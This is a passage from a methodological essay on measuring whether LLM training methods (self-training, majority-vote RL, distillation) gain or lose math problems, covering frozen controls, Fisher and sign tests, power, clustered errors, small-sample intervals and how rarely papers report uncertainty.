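The team chose the difficulty band so that both gains and losses would be visible. They ran the untrained model eight times on each of 10,999 MATH problems not used for training. It solved 1,611 of them between 25% and 75% of the time, and the team kept the 1,163 with solve rates closest to 50%.

Those eight attempts could not also serve as the baseline, because regression to the mean would then look like an effect of training. The team therefore measured every problem again with 128 fresh attempts. The average solve rate rose from 52.2% to 55.2%, although the model was the same. Majority-vote training later raised accuracy on the band by 4.0 points, which would have looked like 7.0 points if the team had used the original eight attempts as the baseline.

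The second measurement removes the false gain, but many problems turned out to be easier or harder than they had looked, and so fall outside the middle of the range. That leaves fewer problems close enough to the line to change status. The band was also designed to have more problems near the line than an ordinary test does, so a model that loses 9% of these problems would lose a much smaller share of an ordinary test.

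### One greedy answer per question

The simplest way to find gains and losses is to ask each question once before and once after training, at temperature zero, which gives what researchers call greedy answers. The audit team did this twice with the untrained model:

| Question set | Apparently gained | Apparently lost | Share that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (200 problems) | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
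| AIME (60 problems) | 2 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Difficulty band (1,163 problems) | 100 | 120 | 18.9 |

The changes in the first row come mostly from rounding differences between batches of requests. Without a control, a researcher could take them as evidence that training destroys more abilities than it creates. On one geometry problem, the two answers were identical for the first 1,523 characters, but one ended with the correct 180 degrees and the other with 120.

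Solve rates across the 128 sampled answers show how little these changes mean. One number theory problem counted as lost although the model's solve rate was 89.8% both times, and an algebra problem counted as gained although its solve rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%. The share of questions that changed is highest on the difficulty band, as expected for questions of medium difficulty.

### Problems lost while accuracy rose

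The team based its main counts on solve rates instead. A problem counted as gained or lost only when its solve rate over 128 attempts moved clearly past one half. Under this rule, the untrained model gained no MATH-500 problems and lost one.

Some false changes remain on the difficulty band, and their number depends on how many evaluations the team runs. Two evaluations of the untrained model gave 4 gains and 5 losses, while four typically gave 10 gains and 8 losses. The trained models had four evaluations each, which gave them more chances to show a gain or loss. A fair control needs as many evaluations as the trained model gets.

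The trained models changed on far more problems. STaR gained 149 problems and lost 106, while its average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.6%. Majority-vote training gained 145 and lost 88. Over 20 comparisons, no problem's solve rate in the untrained model moved by more than 23.4 points, but 58 of STaR's losses and 60 of the majority-vote model's were larger than that. One of these losses was on a problem that involves counting the ones and zeros in 199 written in binary. The untrained model solved it 104 times out of 128, and the majority-vote model 8 times. In the team's published examples, both models correctly wrote the number as 11000111, but the trained model then counted six ones instead of five.

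The balance between gains and losses still depended on the training seed. On 175 problems from the band, majority-vote training with three seeds gained 20, 19 and 18 problems and lost 11, 29 and 24, for net changes of +9, −10 and −6. The first seed alone would suggest a net benefit.

Distillation had the most losses, 177, but many of them came from answers cut off by a token limit. The distilled model copied its teacher's wordy style, and after the first round 65% of its answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, up from 17% before training. Among answers that finished, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. This probably overstates the improvement, because answers to easier problems are shorter and more likely to finish. The audit team left the distilled model's losses out of their conclusions.

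### Never solved before, solved at least once now

The audit team next calculated the expansion rate for the frozen control. In its first evaluation, the untrained model failed 25 of the 60 AIME problems in all 128 attempts. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25, an expansion rate of 28%. Majority-vote training on the AIME problems themselves had a rate of only 14% (3 of 21).

Each of the seven false gains rested on a single correct answer in 128. One of these problems asks for a probability involving subsets of the 15 divisors of 2025. The untrained model typically left out the empty set and divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768. It used the right number once in the second evaluation. The distilled model solved the same problem 49 times out of 128, but the rule counts it as one new problem for both models.

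Requiring two correct answers seems to fix this, since none of the control's seven gains would count. But that zero comes from one comparison, and it was a lucky one. The audit had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, because every training run began with one. Any of the 11 can serve as "before" and any of the other ten as "after", which gives 110 comparisons:

| Correct answers required | First untrained comparison (%) | All 110 untrained comparisons (%) | Majority-vote training (%) | Distillation (%) |
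|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 36.4 |

With a requirement of one, the untrained model's rate ranged from 0% to 36% across comparisons, so the first result of 28% was on the high side. With a requirement of two, the false rate is still 5.8%, or about one problem in 20. The majority-vote model's 4.8% is one problem out of 21. A researcher who relied on the first comparison would have counted that problem as a new ability, although an untrained model gains about as many problems on average.

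The 110 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same 11 evaluations. The team therefore checked how many evaluations a study needs. With only four, the estimated false rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine to get reliably within two percentage points of the result from all 11.

Calculating the false rate from the measured solve rates would have taken less compute, but it gives 4.4% instead of 5.8%. The calculation assigns a solve rate of zero to any problem with no correct answers in 1,408 attempts, when the true rate may just be very low.

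These rates don't apply directly to MATH-Beyond, which used other models, other problems and 1,024 attempts. Its rates of 59% and 66% for distillation look too high to be luck, but the rates of 5% to 10% for three of the models trained by reinforcement learning are harder to interpret without a frozen control.

### Fisher's exact test for one problem

A fixed requirement of two or three correct answers ignores how often the untrained model solved each problem. A statistical test for each problem takes this into account. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version for a model that gets 256 attempts before training and 256 after.

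Suppose the model never solves a problem before training and solves it c times afterwards. If training changed nothing, the c correct answers could have fallen anywhere among the 512 attempts with equal probability. The chance that all of them fall after training is a product of c fractions:

p-value = 256/512 × 255/511 × 254/510 × …

This is a case of Fisher's exact test. It doesn't require knowing the problem's true solve rate, because the total number of correct answers is held fixed and the result depends only on how they divide between the two periods. One new success has a p-value of 50%, so it is no evidence of change. A problem needs at least five successes to be significant at the 5% level (p = 3.1%) and at least seven at the 1% level (p = 0.7%).

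The audit team made the test more sensitive by using a much larger baseline. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pool the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 11 × 128 = 1,408 attempts per problem. All trained models then share the same baseline.
2. For each problem, compare the trained model's 128 attempts with the 1,408. Fisher's test gives the probability of at least as many correct answers among the 128 if the solve rate had not changed. The test is one-sided because it looks only for improvement.
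3. Correct for testing 60 problems at once.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with one of the untrained evaluations in place of the trained model, to see how many false detections it produces.

The larger baseline makes small improvements much easier to detect. If the untrained model failed all 1,408 attempts and the trained model solves the problem in 2 of 128, the p-value is 128/1,536 × 127/1,535, or 0.7%. With only 128 baseline attempts, it would be 25%. Pooling is valid only if the 11 evaluations behave like draws from the same model, and their spread did match what chance predicts.

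The correction in step 3 is needed because 60 tests at the 5% level can produce about three false detections even if nothing has changed. The team controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false detections among all detections. The standard method ranks the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is no more than k × 0.05/60. It then counts the k problems with the smallest p-values as detections, which keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%.

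As a side effect, a model with few detected improvements faces a stricter threshold. Two successes on a problem with no baseline successes count as an improvement only if the model has at least nine detected improvements in total. This could have favoured distillation, which improved on many problems. The team therefore repeated the analysis with the same 1% threshold for every model, and the number of rarely solved problems on which each model improved changed by at most one.

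In step 4, the 11 evaluations of the untrained model produced no detections in 660 tests. The actual rate of false detections could still be as high as about 0.5% per test.

### Distillation and self-training on 60 AIME problems

The first AIME comparison was unfair. Majority-vote training used the 60 test problems and kept only about 50 answers per round, while distillation used a separate set of problems and kept about 247. The team reran the comparison with the same 256 training problems per round for every method and nearly equal numbers of answers for majority-vote training and distillation. In the table, the 22 problems that the untrained model solved in at most five of 1,408 attempts include the ten it never solved.

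| Training | Seed | Accuracy gain (points) | Improved, of 60 | Improved, of 22 rarely or never solved | Improved, of 10 never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0 | 13.0 | 36 | 10 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 14.7 | 37 | 11 | 4 |
| Distillation | 2 | 15.8 | 33 | 8 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 3.3 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −1.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
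| STaR | 0 | 1.8 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Majority-vote training changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points with the three seeds. The average is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, so there is no good evidence that the method helps on AIME. With 128 attempts per problem, randomness in the sampled answers contributes at most about 0.6 points to the standard error of each change, which is too little to explain the spread. A team that trained with seed 0 alone would have reported a significant gain of 3.3 points.

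At seed 0, distillation improved results on 36 of the 60 problems and majority-vote training on 19. On 21 problems, only one of the two methods improved results, and it was distillation on 19 of them (p = 0.0002). Seed 0 was by far the best seed for majority-vote training, which improved results on only four problems with each of the others.

The 22 rarely or never solved problems are the most direct test of whether training extends the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation improved 8 to 11 of them with each seed, compared with 0 to 2 for the self-training methods. With the seeds combined, the p-value for distillation against majority-vote training is two in a million. A regression analysis rejects the explanation that this difference reflects only distillation's larger overall gain, with the odds of success rising by the same factor on every problem. Compared with STaR, distillation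 raised the odds on these 22 problems by nearly seven times the factor its overall effect would predict. The count for distillation may be too low, because 36% to 46% of its answers hit the token limit and could not count as correct.

Only the ten problems that the untrained model never solved could show an entirely new ability, and the result on them is inconclusive. Over all seeds, distillation improved five and self-training improved two (p = 0.35). With so few problems, distillation would have had to improve eight for its difference from self-training to be significant.

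The team also concluded that no self-training run had raised the solve rate on any of these ten problems above about 2.4%, because no run had solved any of them more than once in 128 attempts. This claim is too strong, because the team's own counts include two such problems that self-training improved, and an improvement on a never-solved problem requires at least two successes. The numbers involved are small, however.

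Majority-vote reinforcement learning was even less stable. Three runs used the same problems in the same order, and each started at about 18% accuracy on AIME. After one round they scored 20.8%, 0.0% and 29.5%. In the second run, the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly, so every answer hit the token limit. Stopping the third run after one round would have given a reported gain of 11 points, but a round later its accuracy fell to 9.0% because of the same repetition.

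### Earlier and competing results

The audit team describe their main finding, that self-training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, as a replication. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) had reached the same conclusion two months earlier in a different domain. Strozzi trained Qwen3-4B to write short text-editing programs from two examples of what each program should do. An exact checker decided which of the model's own programs were correct, and the model trained on those.

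| Task set (200 tasks each) | Attempts per task | Untrained model (%) | Self-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

The trained model solved more tasks than the untrained model with eight attempts but fewer with 64. It had become better at finding solutions it already found fairly often and worse at finding rare ones. Strozzi trained four models with different seeds, and with 64 attempts all four solved fewer tasks than the untrained model. The smallest gap was six tasks out of 200. These four results are not independent, because they share a single evaluation of the untrained model, and a lucky result there would make all four trained models look worse.

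Two misleading results in that study resemble those in the audit. On the hard tasks, the first trained model gained 3.2 points in its first round and 3.9 in its second, which could have suggested that self-improvement was speeding up. Over four training seeds, the average gains were 5.1 points and then 2.8. Some types of task also seemed impossible for the untrained model, but each of those groups had at most five tasks. With larger samples, the model solved between 5% and 38% of the tasks of each type.

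Chen and colleagues disagree with part of this account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning and tracked which problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts. On OlympiadBench, ordinary training reduced the share of such problems from 78.5% to 68.7%. But the model also became able to solve some problems during training that the untrained model had never solved, and the researchers argue that larger losses on other problems hide these gains. To preserve the gains, they developed a training method that skips problems the model already solves fairly often.

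With this method, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On three larger sets, the share stayed within half a point of the untrained model's. These results are good evidence that the method prevents most of the losses, but weak evidence that it adds new abilities. The frozen control in the audit gained seven of 60 AIME problems by luck and lost at least two, so a net gain of three out of 30 by chance would not be surprising. Chen and colleagues also trained each method only once.

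The audit can't show that self-training never produces new abilities. All its trained models came from Qwen3-8B, and its main result depends on 22 problems from one contest. Qwen3-8B may have seen the 2025 problems in training. On the ten rarely or never solved problems from 2026, which the model could not have seen, distillation improved results on six and self-training on two, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.17).

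The training was also short, at about 270 updates, and its problems were fairly easy. STaR found a correct answer to at least 80% of them in four attempts, so the model mostly practised what it could already do. Longer training on harder problems might help the model solve more. MATH-Beyond tested two versions of an Nvidia model that had unusually long reinforcement learning. The earlier version solved 9 of the benchmark's 115 problems, and the later one, which had more training, solved 11. A second evaluation of the untrained model would show whether a difference of two problems is larger than chance variation.

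## Testing a claimed gain on a small subset

Most papers that report a gain have no frozen control and publish little more than two scores. Suppose one of them reports that a new method raises a model's accuracy on 100 hard questions from 40% to 48%. The researchers ran the old and new methods once each on the same questions. Assume for now that they chose the questions before seeing any results and that the answer key is right. These are the results by question:

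| | Old method correct | Old method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New method correct | 30 | 18 |
| New method wrong | 10 | 42 |

The new method gained 18 questions and lost 10. A reader who sees only the totals can treat the scores as if they came from two separate sets of questions and add their variances:

unpaired standard error = √(0.48 × 0.52/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100) = 7.0 points

By this measure, the gain is only 1.1 standard errors. But some questions are hard for both methods and others easy for both, and a paired comparison removes this shared difficulty. Count each gain as +1, each loss as −1 and every other question as 0. The mean of these values is 0.08 and the mean of their squares is 0.28, so their variance is 0.28 − 0.08², or 0.274:

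paired standard error = √(0.274/100) = 5.2 points

The 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.3 to 18.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a very large gain.

Miller calls this reduction in error "free" because it takes no extra answers from either model. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation between the two models' results, which is 0.44 here. Pairing would not help if the correlation were zero. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its standard error, its confidence interval and this correlation for every pair of models a paper compares.

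The sign test is exact, so it avoids the bell-curve approximation behind the interval. It ignores the 72 questions on which the methods had the same result. If the methods are equally good, each of the other 28 is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10, in either direction, is then p = 0.18. The split would have to be at least 20 to 8 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

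The same eight-point gain would be much stronger evidence if the new method had correctly answered ten questions the old one got wrong and missed only two it got right. The p-value would then be 0.04. Based on the totals alone, between 8 and 88 questions could have changed, and the p-value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.46. Readers need the results for each question to calculate it.

When a paper doesn't publish these, Wang's rule of thumb is to estimate the paired standard error with the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the two were usually close. In the example, the rule gives 5.0 points, close to the actual 5.2. It can overstate the noise when the two models are very similar, such as two versions from the same training run.

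### How many questions the claim needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of questions, in the simplest case, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain²

Here 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, and 1.96 again to the 5% significance level. With a variance of 0.274 and a true gain of 0.08, the test requires about 340 questions. With 100 questions, the power is 33%, so the test would miss a real eight-point gain about two times out of three. The true gain would have to be about 15 points for 100 questions to give 80% power.

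Low power also exaggerates published gains. On 100 questions, an observed gain must exceed about ten points to be significant. If the true gain is eight points and researchers publish only significant results, the published gains will average nearly 14 points.

Miller calculates that detecting a smaller gain of three points takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. His calculation assumes no run noise in the models' answers. If solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each model answers each question once, as in another of his examples, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

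### What repeated runs add

For a test with K runs of each method, Miller splits the variance in the formula into two parts:

variance = ω² + (σ²_old + σ²_new)/K

The first term, ω², measures how much the two methods' difference in solve rate varies from question to question. The other term is run noise, which shrinks as K grows. Suppose run noise makes up 0.20 of the 0.274 in the example:

| Runs of each method | Standard error (points) | Power on 100 questions (%) | Questions needed for 80% power |
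|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 33 | 336 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 48 | 213 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 62 | 152 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 74 | 115 |
| No limit | 2.7 | 84 | 91 |

If the gain still averages eight points over four runs, the interval is 1.1 to 14.9 points, which excludes zero. But the first gain may have been partly luck, in which case the average will fall.

When more questions are available, adding them takes fewer answers than repeating runs. Running both methods once on 336 questions takes 672 answers and gives 80% power, whereas running both ten times on 100 questions takes 2,000 answers and gives 74%. With a fixed contest such as AIME, researchers can only repeat runs. They should also choose the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until the interval excludes zero, they will find a "significant" gain by chance far more than 5% of the time.

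Studies seem to disagree about how much repeated runs improve precision. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested 16 models five times each on 99 coding problems. For a typical model, about 74% of the variance in its answers came from differences between problems, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around its score by only about 14%. Counting the five runs as 495 separate questions would make that interval half as wide as it should be.

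In paired comparisons, Wang found that run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. This can be true even when the choice of questions is the larger source of noise in a single score. Suppose differences between problems make up 74% of the variance for each of two models, and their solve rates have a correlation of 0.9. Pairing cancels most of the difficulty the models share, so run noise makes up nearly 80% of the variance of the difference between their scores. Repeating runs can therefore make a comparison much more precise, even though it does little for a single score.

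HumanEval has 164 coding problems. According to Wang, two models scoring around 50% on it must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the researcher runs each once and ignores the pairing. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each question's results over five successive stages of training raised the paired difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

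Researchers can also estimate the run noise from repeated runs if they use the results for each question. The usual method takes the standard deviation of the total scores, which is very imprecise with few runs. Wang instead calculates the variance across runs for each question, then averages these variances. In a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and solve rates of 50%, this made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller. The method works only for noise from sampling seeds.

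The number of runs needed to detect a gain rises quickly as the gain shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six coding-agent configurations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a two-point gain required about 9 runs, and detecting a one-point gain required about 36.

### If the researchers tried five filters

Now suppose that the 100 questions came from one of five difficulty filters, and the researchers reported the filter that showed the largest gain. The calculation so far treats the result as the only one they could have reported. If the methods are equally good and the five sets don't overlap, the chance that at least one shows a gain as convincing as 18 to 10 is:

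1 − (1 − 0.092)⁵ = 38%

Here 0.092 is the chance that a useless method would show a gain at least this large on a single set. It is half the two-sided p-value because only gains count. The result was already weak evidence, and it is now close to what a useless method would produce.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five filters, each p-value has to be below 0.01 instead of 0.05. A result of 20 gains against 8 losses, significant on its own at p = 0.04, is no longer significant after the correction. The researchers would need 22 gains against 6 losses, a 16-point improvement. The corrected interval for the original result runs from −5.5 to 21.5 points.

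Filters applied to the same benchmark usually select some of the same questions, so their results are correlated. This makes the correction stricter than necessary, but still valid. The correction fails when researchers don't report every filter they tried, because readers then don't know what number to divide by.

A cleaner solution is to split the benchmark in half at random. The researchers can try any number of filters on one half, then apply the best one once to the other half and report only that result. The second test needs no correction for the filters already tried, but it has fewer questions and so is less likely to detect a real gain.

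### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula also assumes that questions are independent draws. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller adjusts for this with clustered standard errors, which add the products of the errors within each group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum over pairs in the same group of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

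Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. A paired comparison uses the differences between the two models' scores in place of the scores.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

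| Benchmark | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | Translations of the same problem | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP has 9,622 questions, but with a ratio of about three they carry only as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

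Suppose the 100 questions in the invented claim come in 25 groups of four, and gains and losses within a group have a correlation of 0.2. For equal groups of size m and correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is 1.26 here. The standard error rises from 5.2 to 6.6 points, and the interval widens to −5 to 21 points.

Groups aren't always obvious. Contest problems may share a technique, and coding tasks may come from the same project. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray infer the groups from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. They applied the method to tests of how well models resist attempts to make them misbehave. A model won't necessarily make the same mistakes on similar questions, so researchers should check whether results within the inferred groups correlate.

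### Below a few hundred questions

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation usually understates uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

They tested this by simulation, so they knew the true accuracy behind each result. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four test sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each of the 80,000 tests, they calculated several kinds of interval and checked whether each contained the true accuracy. The share that do is called the coverage, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. With 100 questions, the normal interval's coverage was 92.5%, and it was lower on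 smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test's results, also had coverage below 95%.

Perfect scores and scores of zero account for about 1.9 points of the 2.5-point shortfall at 100 questions. Because the true accuracies are spread evenly, every number of correct answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 2 tests in 101 get one of these two scores. The normal interval then has no width and misses the true accuracy. For scores in the middle of the range, the normal interval's coverage is much better than 92.5%.

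The Wilson interval fixes the problem at the extremes. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed score, so a score near 100% seems very precise. The Wilson interval instead contains every true accuracy p that satisfies:

|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Each candidate accuracy therefore has its own standard error. With 30 questions, a true accuracy of 83.3% has a standard error of 6.8 points. The observed accuracy of 96.7% (29 correct out of 30) is 1.96 standard errors above 83.3%, so 83.3% is the lower end of the interval.

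| Correct answers | Normal 95% interval (%) | Wilson 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 30.4 to 49.6 | 30.9 to 49.8 |
| 12 of 30 | 22.5 to 57.5 | 24.6 to 57.7 |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 83.3 to 99.4 |
| 30 of 30 | 100 to 100 | 88.6 to 100 |

The normal-approximation confidence interval for a score of 29 out of 30 includes impossible accuracies above 100% and leaves out plausible ones between 83% and 90%. This matters now that leading models score close to 100% on AIME.

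Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about the true accuracy and update it with the results. If every accuracy is equally plausible at first, the interval after S correct answers out of N is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. For 29 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 83.3% to 99.2%, almost the same as Wilson's.

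For grouped questions, the paper uses a Beta-Binomial model. Each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution around the tested model's overall accuracy, and the number of correct answers in the group varies by chance. The data determine how much accuracy differs between groups. In the simulations with groups, this was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every test size. Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests.

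The simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions. Some made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but the coverage of these intervals generally didn't fall below that of the normal intervals.

The objection is weaker for paired tests of two equally accurate models, the comparison that matters most here. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage for such tests, but the Bayesian method was more reliable when the models differed a lot. For the invented claim, the normal approximation gives p = 0.13 and the exact test gives p = 0.18, so neither result is significant.

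The normal approximation is less reliable when few answers change between methods, even if the test has many questions. Suppose a new method corrects five of the baseline's errors on a 100-question test and introduces no new ones. The 95% normal interval for the gain runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero, but the sign test gives p = 0.06.

Both papers recommend error bars on every score, paired comparisons where possible and an allowance for grouped questions. Miller recommends the normal formulas for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that these work when their assumptions hold, but argue that the safer methods should be the default. They say these methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so researchers needn't decide when a test is large enough. Their argument is convincing for single scores, since a Wilson interval takes one line of code.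 Their paired Bayesian method takes more work, but an exact sign test is a simple alternative when each model answers each question once.

Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better, which a p-value does not. If every split between gains and losses is equally plausible beforehand, 18 gains and 10 losses give a 93% probability that the new method is better. This looks much more encouraging than p = 0.18, but it depends on the starting assumption, and a reader who expects most new methods to change little would get a lower figure. The 93% also includes the chance that the method is better by only half a point.

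### More variation than chance predicts

All these intervals can still be too narrow if results vary more than the underlying statistical model allows. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek studied this on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a test for AI agents. They began with a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and added a parameter that lets results vary more than these two factors predict. The extended model fit the results on both benchmarks much better.

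The agents' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995 between the two models. But standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, so some gaps between neighbours in the ranking are weaker evidence than they appear. If attempts at one task are independent and the solve rate is constant, the number of successes can't vary more than the binomial formula predicts, so the extra variation must have another source. An agent may be unusually good or bad at particular tasks, or conditions may change from run to run.

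The size of the effect depends on how many attempts share the same deviation. If attempts at a task have a correlation of 0.1, the mean of ten attempts has 1.9 times the binomial variance, so the binomial standard error is 27% too small.

Automatic graders are another possible source of variation between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a test of how models use software tools, 23 times. On the same 95 tasks, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If task results varied independently, the standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points, and it would reach that limit only if every task had the same solve rate. With 23 runs, the observed standard deviation could exceed the limit by chance. But in LiveMCPBench, a language model writes new grading criteria for each run and then applies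 them, so lenient or strict grading in a run could shift the results of many tasks together.

### Why no interval repairs a biased filter

A confidence interval shows how much a score might vary by chance, but it is centred on the observed score. If the rule used to select the subset biased that score, the interval is biased too.

In the earlier example of a filter built from a model's own mistakes, the model failed 210 questions, then solved 77 of them when rerun unchanged. A paired comparison of the two runs shows 77 gains and no losses. The normal interval for the "improvement" runs from 30 to 43 points, and the sign test gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³. A Wilson or Bayesian interval would also exclude zero, because none of these methods accounts for the questions having been selected because the model failed them in the first run.

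When the filter favors one model, adding more questions makes a misleading significant result more likely. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but filtering on one model's mistakes gives the other a 4.3-point lead, as in the earlier example with highly correlated solve rates. If the models get different results on 28% of the questions, the difference will be significant about 13% of the time with 100 questions and about 73% of the time with 1,000. The difference is real on the filtered questions, but it doesn't reflect a difference in overall ability.

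Correcting the bias requires information beyond the scores, such as the exact rule used to select the questions, the questions it rejected, or fresh runs of the model it used. The Bonferroni correction requires the true number of filters tried. A faulty answer key or an unfair prompt for the old method also causes bias, which the interval doesn't account for because its calculation assumes that the scores measure the right quantity.

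### How often papers and developers report uncertainty

Few papers include even the basic calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rate may be different among papers that claim gains from new methods.

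The same review found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 46.2% selected at least some questions by a specified rule, such as a difficulty filter. Few benchmarks therefore strictly meet Miller's assumption that questions are drawn at random from a larger population. The resulting intervals are still useful as a minimum estimate of uncertainty, because non-random selection usually adds uncertainty that they leave out.

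Developers differ in whether they report uncertainty. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025. They used the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard (2025), which requires a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for it, while OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, so other developers probably disclosed less.

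Error bars have since become more common, but many are hard to interpret. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI companies mostly plot one standard error on each side of the score, often without a label. These bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, so readers who take them for 95% intervals will think the result is nearly twice as precise as it is. Arawjo found only one report with clearly labelled 95% intervals, from METR, an independent evaluator.

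Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows the distribution of scores over 50 runs on AIME 2025, which has 30 questions. It warns that single-run comparisons on so few questions are questionable, and recommends several runs, standard deviations and statistical tests for small, hard benchmarks.

The settings used to produce a score are often missing too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the token limit. Where both a developer and an outside group had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these details and the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them. Some of the missing details may have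 been in the original reports but left out when volunteers entered the results in the database.

Checks by a second group are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results reported by only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

Benchmark papers on agents seem to disclose less about their evaluations than papers on traditional question sets. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the other four averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what the tests had cost to run. Twelve papers are too few for a firm comparison, but missing details matter more for agents because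 their scores depend on more software and settings.

There is less evidence on how often papers publish their seeds and question lists. Bethard found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 papers, but that finding doesn't show how often researchers published their seeds. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers publish the exact questions in a subset, the filters they tried or the result for each question. Without the results for each question, a reader of the invented claim could not work out the split of 18 gains and 10 losses from the totals of 40 and 48.
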